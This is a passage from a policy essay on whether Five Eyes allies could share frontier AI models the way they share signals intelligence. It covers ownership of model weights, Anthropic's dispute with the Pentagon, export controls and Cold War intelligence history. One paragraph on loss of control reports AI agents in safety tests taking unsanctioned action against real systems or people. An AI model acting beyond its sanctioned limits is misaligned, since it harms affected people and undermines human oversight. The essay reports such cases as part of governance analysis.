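The reply also depends on the supplier continuing to deliver. Each delivery gives the partner a new model to keep, so a partner that intends to cheat would do best to wait until just after one. The figure of 52 already assumes this timing. It doesn't cover a partner that wants the model for one very harmful act, for which G could be far above 40, or a new government that doesn't care about the old relationship. Under hosted access, the supplier could switch the model off when it found out about the misuse. After a transfer, it could refuse to send the next model, but the partner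 could keep using the old one for the purpose that led to the cutoff.

Open-weight models weaken both kinds of threat. Once an open-weight model matches the partner's old copy, keeping that copy gives the partner no advantage, and F is the same as under hosted access. That helps the case for transfer, but the open-weight model also reduces what a partner with hosted access would lose if access were withdrawn. A supplier can therefore enforce its terms by withholding models only if it stays well ahead of what anyone can download and the partner needs that lead.

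## State-held intelligence and privately owned models

When the United States wanted to block foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had to write to Anthropic, which owned and ran the models. It would only have to instruct the NSA, its own agency, to stop sending signals intelligence to an ally.

Sharing a report or a model involves an owner, a holder and someone with the authority to permit or forbid the transfer. In the Five Eyes, one state agency normally fills all three roles. The NSA's reports belong to the US government, are stored on NSA computers and go to GCHQ under an agreement between the two agencies. Presidents and laws constrain the NSA, but no private owner has to consent.

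The developer of a frontier model owns the weights and controls the copies, but its home government can block their export. An ally that wants the weights therefore needs the company to agree and the government not to object, and the two may refuse for different reasons. Developers also rent computers from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which store the weights but may use them only as their contracts allow.

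| What an ally receives | Who owns it | Who holds it | Whose consent the ally needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NSA report | US government | NSA and the ally's agency | NSA's |
| Hosted access to an American model | The developer | The developer and its cloud companies | The developer's, and Washington may object |
| The weights of an American model | The developer | The ally as well as the developer | The developer's, and Washington may object |
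| A model the partners built together | The partners | Whoever their agreement names | The partners', under their voting rules |

### What the company stands to lose

A developer earns its income from the model that an ally would like to share. Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of how much, because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026, compared with $4.59 billion for all of 2025. These figures are more trustworthy than those journalists get from unnamed sources, because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. The 2025 figure is probably the more reliable of the two, because auditors usually examine full-year figures more thoroughly than interim ones.

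The $65 billion revenue figure often quoted for Anthropic is annualised, meaning it projects a short period's sales over a whole year. The filing supports it reasonably well, with third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this is a poor measure of its business because much of the loss came from notes that holders could convert into shares. The company had to record these notes as a larger debt as its value rose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its future bills matter more. According to Mint, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, so it needs its sales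 to keep growing.

An ally that ran its own copy of a model would stop paying the developer for hosted access, though a licence fee could make up for that. A leak could cost the developer much more. Suppose it earns $68 billion a year, a quarter of it from customers who pay because its model is four months ahead. A leak that wiped out the lead would cost it about $5.7 billion, a quarter of four months' revenue. If an ally had a 2% chance of causing such a leak, the expected loss would be about $113 million. The quarter and the 2% are invented, but a government could afford a $113 million fee. That fee would not cover the losses if a thief stayed in the ally's network and copied each new model.

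The developer would also put its trade secrets at risk. As Just Security points out, someone who has the weights can study them to develop a competing system. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidential transfer to an ally would probably meet that test, but if a thief published the weights, the owner could not make them secret again.

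A private developer also answers to its investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The article values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price but $1.27 trillion after the price had risen, and both figures can't be right for the same number of shares. These investors expect profits from models that competitors cannot copy, and they would want to know why if the directors sent the weights abroad.

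Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most company directors to weigh security against profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of AI. The directors could therefore defend sharing a model at a loss for an ally's security, or refusing a profitable transfer that they thought dangerous. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors. A company belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so a government could not outvote the founders on those matters by buying shares.

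### What a contract can obtain

A government can obtain custody of a company's model, as well as use of it, if the company agrees. On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced an agreement with OpenAI to install the company's latest o-series reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory said it would move Venado to a classified network, where its researchers and those of two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would use the models for national-security research. Press accounts later described OpenAI staff delivering the weights of its o3 model in locked cases, under armed guard.

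OpenAI, a leading developer, has let its weights leave its own computers for Los Alamos. Nothing in the laboratory's announcement suggested that OpenAI gave up ownership. The conditions were unusually favourable because Los Alamos is among the best-guarded sites in the country, its users hold security clearances, and the weights did not cross a border. To repeat the arrangement with GCHQ, OpenAI would need to trust a foreign government's security, and the US government could refuse to let the weights leave the country.

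An American agency with a copy of a model might pass it to an ally itself, if its contract allowed that. Under Pentagon procurement rules, "government purpose rights" let the government use a contractor's software for its own purposes, expressly including transfers to foreign governments. These rights usually apply when public and private money together paid for the software. For commercial software developed at private expense, the government normally gets only the ordinary commercial licence. Developers have mostly built frontier models with private money, so the government would have to bargain for the right to share them.

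### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how its own government could use a model. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Fried traces the dispute to July 2025, when Anthropic became the first frontier developer allowed to run its models on classified American networks. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

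Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on how Claude could be used. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fried writes that the government had previously reserved this label for firms it suspected of ties to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of its own work and its contractors' work.

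Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that he had misused one of them and had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold his use of the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington court therefore saw no need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

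Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that evidence of two incidents persuaded the majority. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It criticizes this reasoning and asks whether a cloud company that would cut off a customer for not paying is now a supply-chain risk too.

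The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

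Whatever the courts decide, excluding Anthropic has not given the government what it asked for, which was to use Claude on its own terms. The government could punish the company, and Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has tested that estimate. The government could also buy from others, and by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

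An ally would have less leverage over the developer than the Pentagon has. Few allied governments spend enough on American AI to matter much to a company that earns $17 billion in a quarter, and none can bar the company's products from the American military supply chain. The ally would also have to accept conditions from both the developer and Washington. Intelligence partners attach conditions to the reports they share too, but no private supplier adds its own.

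Fried attributes the Pentagon's position to worry about dependence, since a supplier that can suspend support in a crisis is a weakness in a military operation. Allied politicians made much the same complaint about Washington after the June order. The Pentagon could turn to other American suppliers, but an ally worried about Washington would not see them as a solution.

### Voluntary testing and the British institute

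Companies also let governments test their models before release. According to War on the Rocks, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for such tests, up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no mandatory licence. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that under the order, the US government gets access to a model before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

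Testing agreements can let a government learn what a model can do, and allies could exchange the results as they exchange intelligence. The agreements don't give the government ownership of the model or a right to pass it on, and a company can withdraw from them as long as they remain voluntary.

Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary access, and in September 2026 it lost some of it. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy, made the request. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and gave the reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had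 already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

Britain got the decision reversed within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident about the latest models (NDTV Profit).

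Washington had stopped one of its closest allies from testing a model simply by asking, even though the models would have stayed under the companies' control during the tests. The reversal removed the government's objection, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decide whether to give AISI access. Under the 1956 redraft of the UKUSA Agreement, by contrast, neither side could exclude a category of decrypted messages without the other's consent. Nobody had made a comparable promise to AISI. It is also unclear whether the change is secure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the Telegraph's report, still lists as unanswered whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

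### The "trusted partners" of the G7

Allied leaders had already sought a firmer arrangement. The G7 group of wealthy democracies met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Several delegations discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. A diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

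The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination and told finance officials, regulators and cyber-security experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*), but it did not create the scheme. The "certain trusted partners" that Lutnick exempted on 26 June were American organisations. By September the White House was running a trusted-partner programme for companies that wanted models before their public release, but outsiders were confused about it, as The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported. The programme had the same name as the G7 idea, but there is no public evidence that the idea led to the programme, and no government has announced an agreement that gives G7 countries a right to access.

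The Five Eyes partners are government agencies, so the question of whether to share with countries or companies does not come up. For AI, a list of partner countries would need terms that bind private suppliers, while a list of partner companies would leave governments dependent on whichever firms Washington picked.

### Export controls

Export controls let a government stop a company from sending a model abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models, since anyone could already download them. An exception would have let developers send weights without a licence to companies based in 18 allied countries, including the other four members of the Five Eyes, as well as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South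 Korea.

The rule would thus have identified a group of countries that could receive weights, with more than four times as many members as America has partners in the Five Eyes. It would not have obliged any developer to send them anything. Companies were to comply from May 2025, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

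The replacement is mainly about chips. It requires licences to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) did not mention weights when it announced the change, but the change bears on the legal doubt about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it a significant exception to the bureau's old advice on cloud computing, and notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the bureau thought it lacked the power.

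Without the Diffusion Rule, Washington can still block a particular transfer with a private letter like the one of June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a disputed claim that the government sent that letter because Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If this is true, Anthropic was more willing than its government to share the model with a firm in an allied country.

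Export controls cannot make a company share. A licence only removes the legal obstacle.

### The Defense Production Act and compensation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest American law for making a company supply something. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Its definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign countries, so an order on behalf of an ally could qualify. Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but chose to exclude the company instead.

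The act works best for things a company already sells. The government could probably require a developer to serve the military, or an ally, before its other customers. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply, or one it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that sells only hosted access could argue that these exceptions cover its weights. OpenAI would find that harder to argue because it delivered weights to Los Alamos. A supplier may also refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, which might include restrictions on use. The department can override these exceptions, and no court has decided how they apply to a model.

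The government could instead take a copy of the weights and pay for it. The US Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. The government would also need a law authorising the taking. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without Congress. An existing law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission if it pays afterwards, but it does not cover trade secrets, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights.

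Nobody knows what just compensation for a frontier model would be. The developer would keep its own copy, so the government would not owe the value of the whole company. But the Supreme Court observed in *Monsanto* that the owner of a trade secret loses the property right once others learn the secret. If the government gave its copy to an ally that leaked it, the developer could demand much more.

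### Is blocking easier than compelling?

Blocking a transfer is quicker than compelling one. The June letter took effect within hours, and the government didn't have to pay Anthropic for the sales it lost. American courts have tended to reject claims for compensation when the government withdraws permission to trade across the border. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), for example, a company that had lost its permits to import rifles received no compensation. To compel a transfer of weights, the government would need a law that clearly covered them, would probably face a lawsuit, and might have to compensate the developer. It would also need help from the developer's engineers, who could be slow to give it.

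The claim is weaker for hosted access. The US government's power to block such access is doubtful, and it withdrew the June controls before a court could rule on them. The Defense Production Act gives it a fairly good basis for demanding service, because hosted access is what developers sell.

Governments can also get much of what they want without using any of these laws. The September request kept models from AISI although no published order required it, and RUSI remarks that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". A company that wants government contracts, export permission and a place among the trusted partners has reasons to hand over an early copy for testing. But this pressure has limits, since Anthropic kept its restrictions even when it lost its military business. No American government has yet tried to force a developer to give its weights to an ally, so the claim that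 it would be difficult is a prediction based on the law.

In practice, Washington can promise an ally that it won't block a transfer of weights but can't easily promise that one will happen, whereas the NSA can promise both for its own reports.

### Private firms in signals intelligence

Some Five Eyes intelligence came from private companies. From 1945 to 1975, under what became Project SHAMROCK, the American telegraph companies RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. The companies worried about breaking the law, and in 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, assured them that the government would protect them. A Senate committee later estimated that by the end of the programme NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month.

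PRISM, which Snowden's documents made public in 2013, relied on an American surveillance law that lets the government order companies such as Google and Microsoft to hand over the communications of particular foreign targets. Yahoo resisted an earlier version of the law and lost before a special appeals court in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. GCHQ received some of the PRISM material. A government can therefore force private companies to contribute to what allies share, so for intelligence, blocking is not always easier than compelling.

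But these companies gave up only copies of their customers' messages. RCA lost no sales when the NSA read a telegram, and a rival could not use the telegram to start a telegraph company. The reports an agency wrote from the messages belonged to the government, which could send them to London without asking RCA or Google. An AI company would have to give up the product it sells, because the ally would want the model itself rather than a report. The companies did lose some trust abroad after 2013 because of PRISM, so the agencies' actions still affected their interests.

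Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is a closer match because its product was itself used to gather intelligence. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, as journalists at the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. It sold machines to more than 120 countries, and many of the machines had weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the messages. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentine messages enciphered on Crypto machines.

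The CIA and BND dealt with the problem of private ownership by becoming the owners. The US government could not do that cheaply or secretly with a frontier developer worth over a trillion dollars. It could buy a minority stake, as it did in 2025 with about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and RUSI notes that Trump has favoured doing so with AI companies. A tenth of Anthropic's shares would bring the government some profit but no control over the weights.

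### If the partners own the model

Today's leading developers are privately owned, but a coalition could avoid private ownership by building its own model, as the bridge-power blueprint recommends. The members' agreement could state who owned the weights, who guarded them and who could release them. No private owner would lose sales when a member received a copy. In its ownership, a publicly owned model would be more like Five Eyes intelligence than any American model is.

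However, a coalition that paid for a model wouldn't automatically own it. Companies would probably do much of the work, so the contracts would have to assign the weights, training code and know-how to the coalition. Governments also use the word "sovereign" loosely. RUSI describes a plan for a group of industrial partners, including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If those companies owned the result, an ally that wanted a copy would again need a private company's consent as well as the British government's.

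A public owner would still depend on private suppliers for chips and on the governments that control chip exports. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A coalition that owned its model's weights could therefore still need an American licence to get chips for a data centre in Singapore.

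The NSA can send GCHQ a report on its own authority, but a coalition that jointly owned a model would have to vote on sharing the weights. Under Forethought's voting rules, for example, a member that needed the weights in a crisis might have to wait for enough of the others to agree.

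## Shared threat in the Cold War and over AI

Allies will agree to share a model more readily if they fear the same thing. A common explanation for the closeness of the Five Eyes is that all five members feared the Soviet Union. Without a comparable shared fear about AI, allies' plan to share models might collapse after their first serious disagreement, even if the weights were well protected.

Partners have a "shared threat perception" when they see the same adversary or source of danger, expect similarly severe harm from it, give it similar priority among their other worries, and agree on the response. Two towns on the same river share a source of danger, but a flood might destroy one and only wet the other's fields. Even if both would suffer equally, one may prefer to spend its money on a school. If both want flood defences, they may still disagree about them, because a wall that protects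 the upper town can send more water to the lower one.

### Why a common enemy should help

In *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, the political scientist Walt (1997) argues that states usually ally against whatever threatens them most. He measures the threat a state poses by its power, nearness, offensive strength and apparent intentions. An alliance therefore weakens when its enemy becomes weaker or its members stop seeing that enemy as hostile. It also weakens when a member becomes able to protect itself, or grows so strong that the others start to fear it. Walt defines an alliance as a commitment to military support. The UKUSA Agreement contains no such commitment, so his theory covers the Five Eyes only by extension.

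Intelligence sharing also carries the risk that a partner will pass a report to someone else or send a false one, and secrecy makes either hard to detect. In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), Walsh expects governments to share freely when their interests are closely aligned, because a partner that wants the same outcome has little reason to cheat. When a stronger state doubts a weaker one, it may insist on supervising the weaker state's intelligence service, an arrangement Walsh calls hierarchy. A common enemy can align interests, though his theory doesn't require one.

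In *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, Bock tested the hierarchy explanation on two intelligence relationships and found little support for it. He found more support for the idea that democracies cooperate deeply because they recognise each other as democracies.

A common enemy discourages breaches that help the enemy, but a supplier of weights also has to worry about other breaches. In the earlier example, the partner could gain 40 by breaking the terms after a weight transfer, while the supplier's deterrent was worth only 18. Suppose the partner breaks the terms by selling the weights to a state that both countries fear. The sale also harms the partner, and if that harm is worth 25, its net gain is 15 and the deterrent is enough. But if the partner secretly uses the model to watch its own citizens, the enemy gains nothing and the partner still gains 40, which is more than the deterrent.

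### How far the partners shared the Soviet threat

The documents that made the wartime partnership permanent say little about the Soviet Union. In September 1945 the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy advised President Truman to continue codebreaking with Britain. In their memorandum, which Walsh quotes, they cited the profitable results of wartime collaboration and "the disturbed conditions of the world". Censors have blacked out two lines, and the rest does not name the Soviet Union. Neither does the agreement of 5 March 1946, which covers the communications of every country outside the United States and the British Empire and Commonwealth.

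Britain and the United States signed their signals intelligence agreement on the same day that Winston Churchill, by then out of office, warned an audience at Fulton, Missouri, that an "iron curtain" had descended across Europe. Truman sat on the platform but avoided endorsing the speech. The codebreakers had therefore settled their terms before their governments had a common public position on the Soviet Union.

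By the end of the decade the two governments agreed on much more. Britain was in greater danger, because it was within range of Soviet bombers when most of the United States was not, but both governments thought that Soviet domination of Europe would be a disaster. They worked together on founding a West German state, on the North Atlantic Treaty and on basing American bombers in Britain. According to a CIA report quoted by Walsh, there had "never been any doubt" of Britain's willingness to resist Communist expansion.

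That confidence affected how the Americans reacted to betrayals. When they learned that Soviet agents had penetrated the British civil service, they kept sharing, because they thought Moscow had penetrated the United States and Canada about as successfully. Truman had told Canada's prime minister in September 1945 that there must be similar spies in the United States. If the Americans had doubted Britain's intentions, they might have reacted differently to the same losses.

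Allies agreed less about the threat outside Europe. When Australia and New Zealand signed the ANZUS treaty with the United States in 1951, they wanted protection against a revived Japan at least as much as against the Soviet Union. Britain recognised the Communist government in Beijing in January 1950, but the United States did not do so until 1979.

The United States didn't trust all its allies equally, even when they faced the same enemy. West Germany was on the front line of the Cold War, and the CIA valued the intelligence it received from Reinhard Gehlen, who had run the German Army's intelligence on the eastern front. But American officials suspected that former Nazis on his staff were open to blackmail and that Soviet agents had infiltrated his organisation. They also worried that German politicians might respond to the Soviet threat by accepting neutrality in return for reunification.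 So the CIA put its own staff in each of Gehlen's departments, received all of his reports and insisted on knowing whom he employed. This supervision lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

France was also an ally against the Soviet Union. Webb (2010), reviewing Walsh's later book *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, recounts that the Americans doubted French reliability and saw little value in sharing intelligence with France, so they mostly did not. Webb concludes that in relations between countries, shared interests matter more than trust, although he accepts that intelligence officers in the field might reasonably disagree.

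### Suez and Vietnam

In 1956 the partners had the same enemy but disagreed over what to do. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July, Britain and France secretly arranged with Israel to attack Egypt. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, thought Egypt's president was opening the Middle East to Moscow. President Eisenhower thought a European invasion would do more to push Arab countries towards Moscow. When the fighting began at the end of October, the United States opposed its allies and refused to help support the pound. Britain accepted a ceasefire within days.

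The NSA's *The Suez Crisis*, a declassified internal history, describes the crisis as a dilemma for American intelligence, because two close allies were working against American policy. It also examines how much American officials knew of the invasion plans, and when. The U.S. State Department's *Suez Crisis*, a volume of diplomatic papers, has 138 documents on American efforts to get British, French and Israeli forces out of Egypt between 7 November and the end of 1956.

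The codebreaking partnership continued. NSA and GCHQ officials redrafted the UKUSA Agreement that October, while British ministers were hiding their war plans from Washington.

Vietnam divided the five countries for longer. Australia and New Zealand sent troops, but Britain and Canada did not. In an April 1965 speech in Philadelphia, the Canadian prime minister, Lester Pearson, called for a pause in the American bombing, which infuriated President Johnson. All five governments wanted to contain communism, but they disagreed about how much Vietnam mattered and whether the war would work. Even so, according to historians of GCHQ, its Hong Kong station gave the Americans intercepted North Vietnamese messages.

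Partners could keep these quarrels apart from intelligence because they shared it subject by subject. In November 1956, an American report on Soviet submarines was useful to Britain but did not help it invade Egypt. Walsh lists sharing only on topics where interests align as a standard way for states to limit the risk of cheating. A supplier can do something similar with hosted access by refusing certain requests, but it cannot do this once it has shared the weights. An ally that received a general model for cyber defence could also use it to plan a war that the supplier opposed, so allies who share weights need to agree about more than the Five Eyes did.

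### Agreement on cyber attacks

The five governments agree more clearly about cyber attacks than about any other danger of AI. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber-security agencies issued a joint warning, which appears on the NSA's website as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote. They urged company leaders to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for a breach.

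New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) urgently warns that frontier models can find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. Six officials from five countries signed it, which is good evidence that their agencies consider the threat similarly severe and give it similar priority. New Zealand has no frontier developer, so its agency was not defending a national industry. But cyber-security agencies can be expected to rank cyber attacks highly, and their signatures don't show that finance ministries would do the same.

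The signatories named no hostile state. They seem to have left China out because they were writing for company boards, who need to install updates whoever is attacking. Disagreement about China is possible but seems less likely, because the UKUSA Agreement names no enemy either, and the five countries' agencies had jointly blamed Chinese state hackers in May 2023 for intrusions into American infrastructure.

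The agencies also wrote nothing about access to models or about regulation. When they published the statement, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been switched off for ten days because of the American order. The agencies were urging organisations to use AI for defence while the American government was preventing defenders in the other four countries from using a model meant for that purpose.

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the five countries were more specific when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) contains their communiqué. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists AI and national security last among five priorities, after state threats, terrorism, the security of major events and organised crime. The ministers promised to work with industry on "enabling timely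 access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. They also discussed what might make a model need extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from national exercises in which officials talk through an imagined AI emergency.

The promise of access is the closest the five governments have come to a joint policy on sharing models, but it doesn't specify who would get access, to which models, or who would have to grant it. Within weeks the White House asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AISI, and Britain had no definite commitment in the communiqué to invoke. Walt warned that an ageing alliance can look healthy while ministers issue "innocuous communiqués on schedule", because nobody has asked its members to do anything difficult. The September request was a small test of the alliance between the five governments.

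### China's progress

China looks like the natural successor to the Soviet Union as a shared threat, and the five countries' security services treat it as a common adversary. In October 2023 their heads appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University, and accused China of stealing technology, including AI research, on an enormous scale.

The rise of Chinese models is a less straightforward threat than Chinese spying. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, officials said that Chinese and Japanese models had improved faster than intelligence agencies expected, and that this helped explain the urgency of the June statement. Japan is an American ally, and its company Sakana AI had launched Fugu Ultra, which passes work between publicly available models. Sakana advertised it as a way to get frontier performance without the risk of export controls. Officials who worry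 about that product are concerned with how widely dangerous abilities are spreading, including through allies.

The five countries also have different things to lose. The United States has a lead to defend, and President Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no such lead, so a strong, free Chinese model may alarm their security services but still appeal to their companies, particularly if American models might be switched off again. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings written mainly for Europe, Japan and South Korea, predicts that cheap Chinese open-weight models will remain important in many markets. It recommends keeping Chinese systems out of critical infrastructure but would allow a coalition of middle powers to adapt the open-weight models where it could do so securely.

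### Loss of control, and whether to slow down

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended by acting outside the limits people set for them. The evidence for this grew in 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI recorded 19 cases, over ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two developers published similar accounts in the same month. A loss of control could hurt every country, so in one sense it is the most widely shared danger. But there is no adversary to deter or spy on, and the systems most likely to cause it belong to American companies.

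The five governments have no common position on it. The June statement covers only cyber security. The ministers in Sydney discussed which models need scrutiny, but their communiqué mentions only malicious actors as the source of danger.

British and American leaders disagree on how to respond. At the UN General Assembly in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump has said that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence, and on 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In offering Britain as a broker, Burnham described a role between the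 parties, whereas an ally usually sides with one of them.

The United States has also begun talking to China about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. It may still treat China as an adversary. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear arms, and in 1972 they agreed on how to avoid collisions between their navies. Walt uses such agreements to illustrate cooperation that falls short of alliance, and the Five Eyes continued throughout. But if the two strongest AI powers settle rules between themselves, the other four members will want to know what their closest ally has agreed to, because the danger affects them too.

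The other four governments have also held back from regulating AI, so the split over regulation is not simply between them and the United States. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, New Zealand adopted a self-described "light-touch" strategy that July, and Australia dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails in December. Britain has no law on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They found that 16 dealt with at least three of four stages, from assessing risks to reporting serious incidents, but that only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Governments that cannot regulate the developers directly have mostly given themselves ways to monitor them. They would gain more from international standards than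 Washington, which could bind the main developers but has chosen to use little of that power.

### Dependence on the United States

The June order led some allied politicians to see American control of AI as a danger in itself. *Middle power AI agency* warns that a country that relies on foreign models could keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control over defence, health and industry. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool some of their resources, without breaking with Washington, so that no single supplier or government can stop their most important systems.

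The same paper describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. The draft tells countries that they cannot sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI needs, and also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was apparently an AI organisation that China had launched in July, but the wording could also cover a project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether officials ever sent the letter, so it is better evidence of what somebody in Washington was considering than of American policy.

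The United States cannot share this fear, because it is what the others fear. Walt argues that if one member of an alliance becomes much stronger, it needs its allies less, and they may begin to see it as a threat. Frontier AI could have that effect inside the Five Eyes if it proves as decisive as its developers claim. Walt also thinks that a dominant member can hold an alliance together by paying more than its share or offering favours, and access to good models would be an attractive favour. So whether American superiority in AI unites or divides the partners depends a good deal on how Washington uses it.

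Here is how the candidates compare with the Soviet threat:

| | Same source of danger? | Similar severity and priority? | Agreed response? |
|---|---|---|---|
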